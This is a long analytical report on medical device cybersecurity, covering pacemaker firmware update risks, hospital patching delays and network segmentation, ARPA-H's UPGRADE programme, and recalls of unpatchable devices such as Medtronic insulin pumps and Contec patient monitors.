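AI mainly makes it more likely that someone who wants to attack an implant will know how. In the earlier illustration about Medtronic's ICDs, a rise in the chance of attack from one in a million to one in ten thousand did not justify replacing an implant. It would justify updating one, because the chance would then exceed all three break-even points in the table.

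However easy AI makes attacks on implants, a targeted attack still requires someone who wants to harm the patient. If only one patient in 100,000 has an enemy who would attack an implant, the chance of a targeted attack cannot exceed one in 100,000, and updating would still not be worthwhile in any of the three cases. For patients who do have such enemies, the estimated chance of a targeted attack should be much higher. Former US vice president Dick Cheney had the wireless link of his ICD switched off to prevent such an attack (Zeitler and Kramer, 2021, *What Should Cardiac Patients Know About Device Cybersecurity Prior to Implantation?*).

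Faster discovery also makes staying up to date riskier for patients. If researchers found ten serious flaws in a pacemaker over its life and the maker released a separate update for each, a patient who accepted them all would face roughly ten times the risk of surgery from a single update, or one in 2,500. Fixing several flaws in one firmware release exposes the patient to the risk of only one update. If someone finds a new flaw soon after the visit, the update prevents fewer attacks than the doctor assumed. If it blocks only half of them, the chance of attack must be twice as high for the update to be worthwhile.

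Whether to update also depends on the remaining battery life. A patient who will need a new pacemaker within a year will get one with current firmware, so putting off the update exposes that patient to attack for a year at most.

### The shock from a half-finished update

Qian and colleagues found a reason to update ICD firmware that does not depend on attackers. Their patient, a 56-year-old woman, had survived a cardiac arrest in 2002. Abbott had patched her home monitor, but her ICD, implanted in 2014, still had its old firmware. She was sitting on her couch without symptoms when the ICD shocked her hard enough to lift her slightly off the seat. Two hours later it shocked her again, and she called an ambulance.

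The patient's heart rhythm and blood tests at the hospital were normal, but her ICD was in backup mode. An error code showed that the monitor had connected and disconnected several times in a short period. The old firmware treated this pattern as a possible attack and switched the ICD to backup mode.

In backup mode, the ICD treated any heart rate above 146 beats a minute as a dangerous rhythm. Her doctors had set the limits at 160 and 214. A month earlier, she had a 14-hour episode of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, with a pulse above 150. Another such episode probably set off the shocks, though it might well not have done so under her normal settings. The doctors could not confirm the cause because the ICD keeps no heart recordings in backup mode. They restored her settings, updated the firmware, prescribed medicine to slow her heart and sent her home.

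The new monitor software and the old implant firmware each worked as designed, but they did not work well together. A maker that patches only the part that is easier to update can create a fault that neither part had before. After repeated connections, the newer firmware switches off the radio until someone checks the ICD in person, without changing the treatment settings.

Qian and colleagues cite Abbott's figures, which show that 0.30% of the about 83,000 ICDs that doctors followed with Merlin@home went into backup mode in this way. The rate was 0.19% when measured against all such ICDs sold worldwide. Every case involved an ICD without the new firmware, so the rate among unpatched ICDs was somewhat higher.

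Patients with these ICDs had at least a one-in-530 chance of the device losing its settings if they did not update it, and about a one-in-24,500 chance of needing a replacement if they did. Most patients whose ICDs went into backup mode would not be shocked unnecessarily, but if one in ten were, the risk of such a shock without the update would be about five times the risk of replacement surgery with it. Doctors who deferred the update because nobody had attacked an ICD should have considered the risk of lost settings instead.

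The evidence is limited because the case report describes only one patient, and one of its authors worked for Abbott, which had an interest in promoting the update. But the error code supports the explanation, and Abbott's own software had caused the problem. Without the code, a doctor could easily have attributed the two shocks to atrial fibrillation and stopped investigating.

The woman had come for frequent checks over the years, but nobody had updated her ICD. After treating her, the clinic asked its other patients with unpatched St. Jude implants to come in. By the time of publication, 61 had received the update, with no complications.

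### Why doctors wait

No attacks have been reported, and doctors also worry that the update could harm their most vulnerable patients. Saxon's team found that patients who depend on their pacemakers were less likely to receive the update, and considered this justifiable because a few pacemakers had got stuck in backup mode. Abbott's low complication rates therefore come from a group that underrepresents the patients most at risk.

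Fear of blame may also make doctors reluctant to update implants. If an update fails, the doctor who installed it can see the harm a minute later, but if someone attacks an implant that the doctor chose not to update, people are unlikely to connect the result with that choice.

The programmer's design made it easier to delay the update. Abbott's instructions tell staff who have already declined the update to open the patient data screen and press a button there. A doctor who postponed it therefore had to remember to look for it later, so some delays probably became permanent. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* (Woods, Coravos and Corman, 2019) cites an early study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit. The share was still about 25% in late 2019. The two figures cover different groups of implants, but they suggest that few patients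 who missed the first opportunity got the update later.

Woods and colleagues, who campaign for better device security, present the 25% update rate as a success. It is a success compared with surgically replacing hundreds of thousands of pacemakers, which would have caused far more harm. But it is poor protection against attack, because three out of four patients kept the flaw.

### What patients want to know

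Patients told the FDA that they want to control how much they hear about security flaws. According to Zeitler and Kramer, patients also want to learn of a danger as soon as someone identifies it, even if no remedy exists. In the St. Jude case, however, the FDA held back its safety notice until the monitor patch was available. The delay spared patients months of worry about something they could not fix, but most would apparently have preferred to know. In 2019 the FDA's patient advisory committee also asked for consistent messages that make clear when patients need to act.

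Gesund.at's *Cybersicherheitsrisiken von Herzimplantaten* (2024) notes that discussing medical risks before implantation is standard, but discussing security risks is not. It reports on a University of Trier study that argues for including security risks. Zeitler and Kramer, who treat heart implant patients, see arguments on both sides. A long list of possible dangers may frighten people and crowd out more important information in a short appointment. But a doctor who leaves out security risks is deciding for patients what they should know about their own treatment.

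Patients differ in how much they want to hear, so a clinic could ask each one before the operation and record the answer, which would also make later warnings easier to handle. In Zeitler and Kramer's experience, most patients who hear of a warning notice only the word "pacemaker" and do not know which brand or model they have, so clinics get many calls from people whose implants are not affected. Zeitler and Kramer want doctors to give patients the details of their device at implantation, and clinics to keep a searchable database of who has which model. Such databases are expensive, but without one a clinic would struggle to find the patients who need an update. As AI makes warnings more frequent, the clinic would have to repeat that search more often.

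For the update itself, a patient needs to know whether they depend on pacing, how long the battery will last, and that about one update in 25,000 has led to surgery. Qian and colleagues would also tell patients that keeping the old firmware carries a risk of backup mode.

### Updating an implant from home

If a pacemaker could update itself through a phone or home monitor, the maker might reach nearly all patients within weeks, as happened with the Merlin@home patch. Parts of such a system exist. MedTech Dive reported on a Medtronic app that lets some of the company's pacemakers exchange data with a patient's phone, without a separate monitor. Doctors also remotely program insertable heart monitors, which give no treatment. *Real-world Characterization and Use of Insertable Cardiac Monitor Remote Programming* reports that doctors reprogrammed nearly a quarter of patients' LUX-Dx monitors,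 mostly remotely.

With pacemakers and ICDs, makers and doctors have been more cautious. In the Biotronik sessions that Prasad and colleagues counted, and in the home visits of Kloosterman and colleagues, someone brought the patient and the programming device together. *Realtime Remote Programming in Patients Carrying Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* describes a system in which a physician stayed beside the patient throughout. It concludes that patient safety and security are the remaining obstacles, now that the technical ones are solved. All three studies concern treatment settings, which a doctor can change back within seconds, whereas replacing the firmware is a bigger step.

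Firmware updates are further along for hearing implants. In July 2025, Cochlear (2025) announced US approval of an implant with upgradeable firmware. Until then, its customers could usually get new features only by buying a new external sound processor. A failed update could leave someone unable to hear, which is serious but not life-threatening.

Abbott updated 406,000 heart implants, about a quarter of those in use, so there were about 1.6 million in all. If it had updated all of them at home with the same complication rates, about 65 patients would have needed surgery and about three would have fainted, possibly while alone, driving or on the stairs. The rates would probably be higher at home, because nobody would be holding a wand in place, and a phone can lose its connection or run out of power. Engineers could reduce the danger by having the implant store the complete new firmware before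 it stops running the old one, if it has enough memory.

A mistake in the patch itself would also reach everyone before anyone noticed. Boston Scientific recently made such a mistake in a clinic update meant to fix a battery problem rather than a security flaw. The battery problem could push a pacemaker into Safety Mode, a permanent state with limited pacing. The FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* explains that the company released the new software in August 2025 and warned of unintended effects a month later. In some patients, a magnet near the pacemaker made it misread its battery test and switch off its long-range radio, which remote monitoring needs.

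Boston Scientific issued a second update in March 2026, so patients who already had the first needed another session with a programmer. The correction covered more than a million pacemakers, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*. By then the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the issue as a whole. The FDA's notice does not specify how many, if any, the faulty software caused. Clinics installed the first update gradually, which left more time to stop the rollout than automatic home updates would have, and many patients had not received it when the company discovered the side effects.

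The FDA and Australia's regulator, the TGA, asked clinics to promptly call in the patients in most danger and to update the others at their regular visits. Makers could also stagger home updates, starting with a few hundred patients who do not depend on pacing.

Remote updating would also weaken the protection of short radio range. If the maker's server could send firmware to every implant, an intruder on that server might reach thousands of patients at once. Each implant would need a reliable way to check that new firmware came from its maker, and some older implants have none. *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker* (Laskov, 2026) reports that researchers found no such check in one pacemaker model, though they demonstrated attacks only at close range. *NTNU-studenter avslørte sikkerhetshull i pacemaker* (Jørgenrud, 2026) probably describes the same work, in which students at a Norwegian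 university ran their own code on an implant.

A safer compromise would be for the phone or home monitor to deliver the firmware in advance and for the clinic to activate it. The visit would be shorter, but the doctor would still have to decide whether to update, and most of Abbott's updates stalled at that decision. For patients who do not depend on pacing, a much simpler change to the clinic's programmer may help more. It could offer the update again at every visit until someone installs it or records a reason not to.

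## Patching and shielding devices in a hospital

Patching an infusion pump or a patient monitor requires no surgery, and staff can do it while no patient is attached, so the medical risk is much smaller than with a pacemaker. The main difficulty is the amount of work. A large hospital owns thousands of connected devices from dozens of makers, uses many of them all day, and usually has to wait for the maker's permission before changing a device's software.

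For *Patching Up*, Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people at nine healthcare organisations and three device makers, and collected update records for 25 devices. They found patching so laborious and costly that they question whether the conventional approach can succeed in healthcare without overwhelming it. The paper came out in August 2025, before the 2026 AI models began adding to the list of known flaws.

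### From the equipment list to the installed patch

A hospital first has to know which devices it owns. Pumps and monitors move between wards, and a list that gives only the make and model is often too vague. In March 2026, GE HealthCare began recalling CT scanners over a flaw in how an attached image server checks who is logging in. Iversen (2026), in *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*, reports that the recall covered only 24 US scanners, those whose server came with a particular subscription. A hospital that had recorded only "Revolution Apex CT" would have had to investigate further to learn whether its scanner was affected.

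*FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall* (Iversen, 2026) describes a second GE HealthCare recall, which covered certain versions of a program for viewing scans. The flaw could expose passwords on the workstations where people used the program, so hospitals had to find each of those workstations and check which version it had. Software components hidden inside devices are even harder to trace. Health-ISAC advised hospitals to consult each device's software bill of materials (SBOM) to find devices with the January 2026 flaw in telnetd, an old remote-login program.

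Hospitals can scan their networks automatically for flawed equipment, but ordinary scanning programs send test messages to every device, which can crash some older medical equipment. Many hospitals therefore use tools that only listen to network traffic. HIT Consultant, a health technology news site, reports that 89% of healthcare organisations scan for flaws quarterly and far fewer do so monthly. With quarterly scans, a new flaw goes unnoticed for about 45 days on average unless someone reads a security advisory about it first. According to TechInformed, a US government advisory warns that the Medusa ransomware group can use newly announced exploits within 24 hours.

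The next step is to match the equipment list to published advisories and decide what to fix first. The security consultancy Clearwater reports that CISA issued a directive in June 2026 to prioritise updates by risk, replacing older rules that relied on CVSS scores and a list of flaws already under attack. CISA's directives bind only federal agencies, but private hospitals can use the same approach. They need to consider risk because a flaw has the same CVSS score in a pump in intensive care as in a spare pump in a cupboard.

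The hospital needs a patch that the device's maker has approved. Suppliers patch most critical flaws in products other than medical devices within about 14 days, according to HIT Consultant. But a hospital generally cannot put Microsoft's patch straight onto a CT scanner, because the patch might interfere with the scanner's own software. The maker tests it first, and *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025) identifies this testing as a cause of delay. It also reports that hospitals usually know little about the flaws in the devices they buy, and that makers have little to do with security after the sale.

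Allani writes in *Medical Device Defence* that makers most often do not reply when hospitals ask about known flaws, but the paper's summary gives no count. At least some of this silence may have a more sympathetic explanation, since the makers interviewed by Kustosch and colleagues also found updates a heavy burden.

Once a patch exists, the hospital has to install it when the device is free. A CT scanner may have appointments all day and emergencies at night. A single pump is easier to spare, but there are many more pumps to update. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pumps of one model, and a technician needs half an hour to find, update and test each one. Installing one firmware release would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. Four releases a year would occupy that person full time.

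Finally, the technician installs the patch and checks that the device still works with the systems it connects to. A monitor that passes its own test may still fail to send alarms to the central station. The hospital also has to record the new software version in its inventory, or its next search for vulnerable devices will start from incorrect information.

The best detailed evidence on where patching stalls comes from servers. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) examined 132 delayed patching tasks over four years at an Australian state health agency and the contractor that patched its 1,500 servers. Most of the delays occurred during installation, and the main cause was poor coordination between people. In one case, staff allowed a week to upgrade an outdated web browser on some servers, but the upgrade took 11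 months. For part of that time, the contractor was waiting for someone to approve a quote.

The study covered only delayed tasks, so its results don't show how often patches are late. Medical devices probably make coordination harder. The agency had two organisations meeting every fortnight, whereas a hospital has to coordinate with dozens of manufacturers and with the nurses and doctors who need the equipment.

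When a device cannot be patched in time, the hospital typically records an exception to its patching rules. According to Allani, the device then stays on the network without extra protection, and the exception becomes permanent because nobody reviews it. If every exception had an expiry date, someone would at least have to reconsider it.

Some hospital groups have tried to install patches faster since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, the information chief of Jefferson Health in Philadelphia describes agreeing with other departments on same-day patching windows. UNC Health in North Carolina was preparing its clinical teams for maintenance at shorter notice. Robert Eardley of University Hospitals in Cleveland expected software to change nightly, which would require fully automated tests.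 Such tests could work for appointment or records systems, but they are much harder for a pump, because someone may need to measure how much fluid it delivers.

### How long patching takes

The most quoted figure for the average time taken to apply critical security updates to hospital equipment is 491 days. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gives this figure in *Operation Patchlight*, and Hodson (2026) cites him for it in a trade magazine's report on a Siemens Healthineers research contract. Brundage links to slides that ARPA-H prepared in June 2024 for teams thinking of applying to UPGRADE, its hospital patching programme. These slides are the earliest traceable source, and ARPA-H was using them to explain why its own programme was needed.

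Brundage and Hodson do not say how many hospitals or devices the 491-day average covers, or whether the count starts when someone publishes the flaw or when the maker releases a patch. ARPA-H says less precisely on its web pages that patching can take over a year. In its launch announcement, printed in Healthcare Facilities Today as *ARPA-H Announces Program to Automate Cybersecurity in Healthcare*, the agency blames slow development of fixes as well as slow installation. If the 491 days include both, hospitals are responsible for only part of the delay.

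The average can also mislead if a few devices go unpatched for years. If a hospital patched nine devices in 60 days each and left a tenth unpatched for 12 years, the average would be about 490 days. "Over a year" is plausible for many devices, but the exact number should be given little weight until someone publishes the measurement behind it.

Better documented figures exist for hospital software in general. The HIPAA Journal reports that Cobalt, a company that tests its clients' defences by attacking them with permission, found that healthcare organisations took a median of 58 days to fix serious problems. CISO2CISO reports from the same data that they fixed only 57% of serious problems and took 244 days to fix half of all serious problems. The two times probably differ so much because the median covers only problems that were fixed, while the 244-day figure also includes those still open.

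Even the shorter time leaves little margin. The WannaCry attack began in May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

The other popular figure, that 53% of hospital equipment has critical flaws, comes from the security company Cynerio. It published the figure in January 2022 after analysing equipment at more than 300 hospitals and other facilities that used its products. The figure covered both connected medical devices and other internet-connected equipment, a category that in hospitals includes phones and cameras. The FBI quoted it in a 2022 report, and First Health's *Centralized Patch Management*, a sales page, attributes it to that report. Hodson takes it from a review article.

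The claim became broader as people repeated it. Brundage applies it to "medical equipment at American hospitals", although Cynerio's customers were not all American. By June 2026, Hodson was applying it to all hospital equipment "currently". Cynerio's original finding draws on a large sample, but the company sells protection for such devices, and the finding is nearly five years old. It also counts flaws without showing whether an attacker could reach them. The finding is fair evidence that serious known flaws were common in connected hospital equipment in 2022, but it is a poor guide to the share of equipment affected today.

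Other widely quoted percentages are shares of organisations rather than devices. HIT Consultant reports that 99% of healthcare organisations have at least one device with a flaw that attackers are known to exploit. A hospital with thousands of devices could patch 999 in every 1,000 and still be among the 99%.

The newest figures suggest that hospitals are falling further behind. Paubox's *Healthcare cybersecurity risk remediation drops to 6%* reports that healthcare organisations fixed 6% of the security risks identified in the first half of 2026, down from 23% a year earlier. The average organisation also encountered 60% more critical or high-severity flaws. If all risks grew by 60%, that growth alone would have cut the share only to about 14%, so hospitals must also have fixed fewer than half as many as a year earlier. These risks include old administrator passwords and problems at suppliers,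 so the fall may be weak evidence about how well hospitals patch pumps or monitors. Paubox sells secure email to healthcare organisations and is summarising someone else's analysis. But a fall is what one would expect if AI finds flaws faster while hospital staffing stays the same.

### Protecting a device that still has the flaw

While a hospital waits for a patch, it can make the flaw harder for attackers to reach. Each measure has drawbacks, and the most protective ones usually disrupt care the most.

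| Measure | What it protects against | What remains | Cost in care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Attackers and malicious software coming from elsewhere on the network | Attacks through a permitted connection or by someone at the device | A missing rule can block drug tables, results or alarms |
| Switching off an unused service | Attacks on that service | Flaws in the rest of the device | Little, unless a technician needed it for repairs |
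| Monitoring traffic | Long, unnoticed attacks | The damage done before anyone reacts | A false alarm can lead staff to isolate a working device |
| Disconnecting from the network | All attacks over the network | Tampering by hand or from a USB stick | Staff enter settings and readings by hand, and remote alarms stop |
| Removing from use | Every attack on that device | Flaws in whatever replaces it | Delayed or cancelled treatment if there is no spare |

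To segment a group of infusion pumps, network staff first list the connections the pumps need, such as those to the patient record system and the server that supplies their dose limits. They then block everything else, including the internet. Before enforcing the new rules, it is sensible to spend a few weeks logging what they would block, because a rule could cut off an important but infrequent connection, such as a monthly update of the drug tables, without anyone noticing at first.

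Segmentation becomes more attractive as AI finds more flaws. A patch usually removes only the flaws that somebody has reported, while one set of network rules also blocks many attacks on flaws that nobody has found yet. If researchers discover forty flaws in a pump and an attacker can reach them only over the network, the rules written for the first flaw will often protect against the other thirty-nine. The rules fail if the attacker controls the server that the pumps have to trust. Hospitals therefore need to patch that server especially quickly, which they can often do because it is usually an ordinary computer.

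Health-ISAC told hospitals to switch off telnetd, a remote-login program, wherever possible, to update it where they could, and to isolate devices that needed it. Switching it off was the best immediate remedy for devices that did not use it. Updating was less useful for medical equipment than Health-ISAC implied in its bulletin, because a hospital can install a new version on its own servers but would normally need the manufacturer to release one for a patient monitor.

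In Fresenius Kabi's 2021 case, the company had a corrected version of the firmware for its infusion system, but about 1,200 units needed new hardware to run it. Hospitals had to keep those units isolated until the company supplied replacement parts, so they had to plan for isolation lasting more than a few days.

A maker may also be able to offer only temporary protection at first. In November 2026, *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) described a Class II recall of IntelePACS, Intelerad's program for storing and viewing hospital scans. An attacker could take over an administrator's session, alter or delete scan data and lock out legitimate users. Intelerad told hospitals to strictly limit access while it developed patches. Few people need administrator rights, so restricting them disrupts little work, but blocking all outside connections would delay diagnoses if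 radiologists read emergency scans from home.

When the FDA told hospitals in 2015 to disconnect Hospira's Symbiq pumps from the network, it warned that staff would have to update the drug tables on each pump by hand, which was laborious and prone to error. Disconnecting a pump could therefore replace a small risk of attack with a larger risk of an ordinary dosing mistake. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023) notes that removing old equipment also has a drawback, because it may still provide care that the hospital cannot easily replace.

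Clinicians can also undo a protective measure if it slows them down. Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven, interviewed in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), notes that ward computers often stay logged in for a whole shift. Hospitals also let clinicians open any record in an emergency, then check afterwards whether they had good reason. Preuveneers thinks security controls have to fit the way people work, or people will bypass them. Network rules have an advantage over extra passwords on a pump because nurses do not notice the rules unless they block something necessary.

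### What an outage does to patients

Hospitals have good reason to worry about outages, whether an attacker or a careless update causes them. The WannaCry attack led to the cancellation of an estimated 19,000 appointments in England, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's technology agency had warned hospitals before the attack to install the patch. The audit office also concluded that hospitals would have been protected even without the patch if they had managed their internet firewalls better, which is a strong argument for shielding devices.

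Saira Ghafur and colleagues at Imperial College London later compared hospital activity during the attack with normal weeks. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients, but the researchers found no increase in deaths. The disruption lasted only about a week, and the worst-affected hospitals could send patients elsewhere, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of longer outages.

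Studies of American ransomware attacks found more harm. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota studied attacks between 2016 and 2021 using records from Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. About three in 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally died there, compared with about four in 100 of those already in hospital when an attack began. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in those years. Looking only at patients already admitted was sensible because ambulances take some new patients elsewhere during an attack, and those who still arrive may be sicker or healthier than usual.

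A hospital with excellent security can still be harmed by an unpatched computer at a neighbouring hospital. In May 2021 a ransomware attack disrupted a group of hospitals in San Diego for about four weeks. Christian Dameff and colleagues found that two nearby emergency departments treated about 15% more patients and received 35% more ambulances than before the attack, and that patients waited longer.

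Cyberattacks can rarely be linked clearly to individual deaths, but King's College Hospital in London confirmed one such case in 2025. A ransomware attack on its blood-testing laboratory the year before had delayed a patient's results, and the hospital's review named the delay as one of several factors that contributed to the death.

Hospitals report more harm in surveys than the mortality studies can confirm. Brundage cites figures showing that 61% of US hospitals say ransomware has affected clinical care and 17% say it has led to serious patient harm. Recovery from a major attack took more than 100 days for 76% of healthcare organisations, according to an analysis by the security company Trellix in ThreatBeat's *OT vulnerabilities increasingly leave health care open to attacks*. Trellix adds that an attacker can stop clinical work through non-medical systems, such as a building's ventilation.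 A hospital that patches only its medical devices could therefore still have to close its operating theatres.

A faulty update can do similar damage without any attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update for its protective software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Hospitals postponed operations and appointments. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later detected disruptions at 759 hospitals, about a third of those they were monitoring, although CrowdStrike disputed their method. The company had distributed the update to all those computers in just over an hour, and faster patching would only have spread the fault sooner.

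Same-day patching is safest when a hospital starts with a few devices. It could update its spare pumps first, use them on one ward for a day or two, and then update the rest. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the hospital can isolate the remaining pumps from the network while the test runs, with only modest disruption.

### UPGRADE

ARPA-H launched UPGRADE in May 2024 to speed up this work, promising more than $50 million. The agency wants to find flaws in hospital equipment, prepare fixes and deploy them largely automatically, in days instead of months. No such system existed at the time, according to Healthcare Brew's *A pro explains how to upgrade patch management in healthcare* (2024).

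ARPA-H's *UPGRADE* divides the work into four parts: a platform on which hospital staff manage flaws and fixes, a set of *digital twins* (detailed software copies of the hospital's equipment and network), tools that detect flaws, and tools that develop defences against them. A hospital could try a change on the digital twin first to see, for instance, whether a new firewall rule stops a monitor from sending alarms.

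ARPA-H later chose ten teams and committed up to $43 million to them, with payment depending on each team meeting its milestones. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* describes their tasks. Aarno Labs is working on automatically written fixes with a mathematical proof that they behave as intended. Galois wants to protect devices by changing their settings and the network around them. Northeastern University is building digital twins for a whole hospital system, and HRL is trying to imitate how expert hackers work.

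In June 2026, Hodson reported that Siemens Healthineers and its partners had a budget of $6.9 million for the first phase of their project, SHIELD. They plan to simulate how patients and staff move through a hospital and use the results to choose which equipment to patch and when. They will also use the simulation to suggest other rooms, machines or appointment times for the patients affected. Hodson writes that the project is meant to address delays that occur because security teams are too small to install every available update and because clinical staff postpone updates for fear of disruption.

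Few results from UPGRADE are public. Galois reported that all ten teams had met for a hackathon, where they connected their tools and worked on problems modelled on real hospitals. The company called the event successful but gave no patch times. As of early December 2026, no hospital appears to have published evidence that UPGRADE shortened its wait for a patch.

The programme addresses some of the slowest steps. SHIELD deals directly with finding a time when a device is free, and digital twins could shorten testing and make clinicians less afraid of an update. If Dissanayake and colleagues' findings also hold for devices, these steps cause much of the delay. However, several teams are working mainly on finding flaws, which was a sensible priority in 2024. Forescout's AI search has since shown how cheaply flaws can be found, so further progress in finding them may simply lengthen the hospital's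 list of flaws to patch.

UPGRADE does less to shorten the wait for the maker's approval. Even if a tool writes a good fix for an infusion pump within an hour, a hospital that installs it without the maker's consent takes responsibility for how the pump then behaves, and few hospitals are likely to accept that. Siemens Healthineers is the only large device maker leading an UPGRADE team, and it can approve fixes only for its own products. Galois' approach avoids part of the problem, because a hospital can change its own network without asking anyone. ARPA-H could help most by getting more makers to agree in advance which automated tests they would accept as grounds for approving a patch.

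## When no patch will come

Some flaws never get a patch because the device can't run corrected software, the maker has stopped supporting the model, or the maker no longer exists. AI will probably make this more common, because it can search a discontinued pump's software as easily as a new pump's, while nobody may be paying engineers to fix the old one. The owner then has four choices.

| Choice | In favour | Against | Who usually pays |
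|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the device, with safeguards | Treatment continues without surgery or retraining | The flaw remains, and someone has to maintain the safeguards | The hospital, or a patient who has to be more careful |
| Disconnect it | Stops attacks over the network at once | Remote alarms and readings stop, and many implants have no such option | The hospital, mostly in staff time |
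| Replace it | Removes the known flaw | The new device costs money, takes time to learn and may have flaws of its own | The maker if it offers an exchange, otherwise the hospital or an insurer |
| Remove an implant surgically | Ends any danger from the implant's software | The operation can harm the patient, who also loses the treatment unless a new implant takes over | Insurers and patients, although makers often supply a new implant free after a recall |

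### Insulin pumps that some patients wanted to keep

On 27 June 2019, the FDA told patients with the MiniMed 508 and several MiniMed Paradigm insulin pumps to switch to better-protected models (*Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks*, 2019). Someone nearby could have changed a pump's settings by radio and made it deliver too much or too little insulin. Medtronic could not adequately update the pumps, so it recalled them and offered patients alternatives. Health Data Management's *FDA issues cybersecurity warning about Medtronic insulin pumps* reports that the company had identified 4,000 US patients who might be using an affected pump and was asking distributors to help find others.

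Replacing an unpatchable insulin pump makes sense for most patients because it requires no surgery, although they have to learn a new device that can cause harm if they set it incorrectly.

However, some patients had sought out the old pumps because of the flaw. In 2015, a group of patients and engineers began publishing OpenAPS, free instructions for connecting an older Medtronic pump to a glucose sensor and a small computer. The computer adjusted the insulin automatically, which few commercial products could do at the time. It could control the pump only because the pump accepted radio commands from equipment that Medtronic had not approved. A newer pump would reject those commands, so patients who switched would lose the system they had built. They would also lose it if they kept the old pump and followed Medtronic's advice not to connect unauthorised equipment.

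The FDA only recommended the switch, so patients could keep their pumps. Nobody appears to have published how many did. Medtronic notified affected customers again in January 2023, three and a half years after its first letter (*URGENT*, 2023), which suggests that the company thought some pumps were still in use. It would have had trouble finding them all, since many OpenAPS users bought their pumps second-hand and would not have been on a distributor's list.

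Keeping the old pump could be a reasonable choice. Low blood sugar is a common danger for people who take insulin, and the FDA knew of no confirmed harm from the flaw. A patient whose blood sugar was much steadier with the homemade system might have been worse off switching pumps than accepting a small chance of attack.

In April 2025, Baxter permanently withdrew its Life2000 ventilator, which helps people breathe at home or in hospital, after its own tests found a security flaw. According to the FDA's *Recall Alert*, someone with physical access to an unattended ventilator could have changed its settings. Baxter had no reports of serious injuries or deaths. It told home patients to ask their doctor about other treatment, find another equipment supplier, and then return the ventilator.

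The FDA put the ventilator in Class I, its most serious recall class, and the insulin pumps in Class II, even though an attacker could reach the pumps by radio. The difference probably reflects how quickly a patient can die when a ventilator stops. For the same reason, patients needed a working replacement before giving up the old machine. Baxter also said it would not update the ventilators to fix an earlier problem with a low-gas-pressure alarm, so a patient who kept one would have faced both that problem and the security flaw.

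### Contec: a backdoor or a careless design?

The Contec CMS8000 is a Chinese patient monitor that came out around 2011. Resellers also sell it under other names, including Epsimed MN-120. On 30 January 2025, US agencies warned that the monitor sent patients' data to an outside internet address and that an attacker could control it remotely. CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* gives the worst flaw a CVSS score of 9.8 and warns that someone could attack every affected monitor on a network at once. Neither CISA nor the FDA knew of any attack.

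Both agencies said that the software contained a backdoor. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) uses the word for a function hidden from users that can let outsiders bypass security controls. The agency told hospitals to unplug the network cable and switch off any wireless connection. It told them to stop using the monitor if staff relied on remote monitoring or could not switch off the wireless connection. Some units had Wi-Fi or mobile connections that the FDA had never authorised.

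Claroty, the security company that later tested an AI agent on refrigeration controllers, examined a monitor and disagreed that it had a backdoor. It saw a dangerous design but no sign of malice. SC Media's *Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 monitors may allow faulty patient readings* dates Claroty's report to 2 February, three days after the government's warning. According to SecurityWeek's *Contec Patient Monitors Not Malicious, but Still Pose Big Risk to Healthcare*, Claroty found the internet address in the operator's manual, which told hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring system. Because the address was public, a monitor that could not find the hospital's system might send its data out over the internet.

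The manual is good evidence against a secret operation, because a company that wanted to steal data would be unlikely to print the destination. But the manual does not show that the data was safe. Arnett reports that the address belonged to a Chinese university and that CISA saw the monitors try to connect but observed no communication. The FDA, however, says that a monitor starts sending patient data out once it is connected to the internet. Both accounts could be true if the monitors sent data and nothing at the address replied.

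The two explanations led to nearly the same immediate advice, since Claroty also told hospitals to block the address and to replace the monitors unless Contec changed the firmware. The disagreement matters more when a hospital has to decide whether to trust a patch. A hospital could use Contec's patch after independent testing if the company had been careless, but new software from Contec would be hard to trust if it had hidden the function on purpose.

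Contec released a patch by July 2025, but it removes all of the monitor's network functions, so a patched monitor works only at the bedside. That is adequate in a small clinic where a nurse is always in the room. A ward where one nurse watches many patients from a central station needs new monitors, and the FDA's notice includes no offer of funding for them.

The recall also went badly. FDA inspectors visited Contec in June 2025, and the agency's warning letter that October, *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd* (2025), lists what they found. Contec had not checked whether customers understood what the recall asked them to do. Its letter to customers contained a paragraph missing from the copy it gave the FDA. It had also failed to log several complaints made through online shops. The FDA began steps to block imports of all Contec's devices until the company corrected the problems, which protects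 future buyers but not clinics that already own the monitors.

Politicians treated the case mainly as a national security issue. Florida's attorney general sued Contec and its Miami reseller in June 2025, alleging deceptive business practices, according to WUSF's *Florida's AG sues Chinese maker of patient monitors, alleging cybersecurity risks* (2025). StateScoop reports that the governor of Texas ordered state agencies and public universities to list all their medical devices that can transmit data. In May 2026, US Senator Tom Cotton (2026) asked the FDA and CISA to review Chinese-made devices cleared before 29 March 2023, when the new security requirements took effect.

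The Texas list would be useful for devices from any country. Cotton's proposed review is narrower than the problem, because older American devices also have flaws that nobody can patch, as Medtronic's pumps did. The cut-off date may also be too early. The FDA's warning letter criticises the security testing of two Contec ultrasound systems whose file numbers indicate that their applications date from the second half of 2023.

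### Argus II: an implant without a maker

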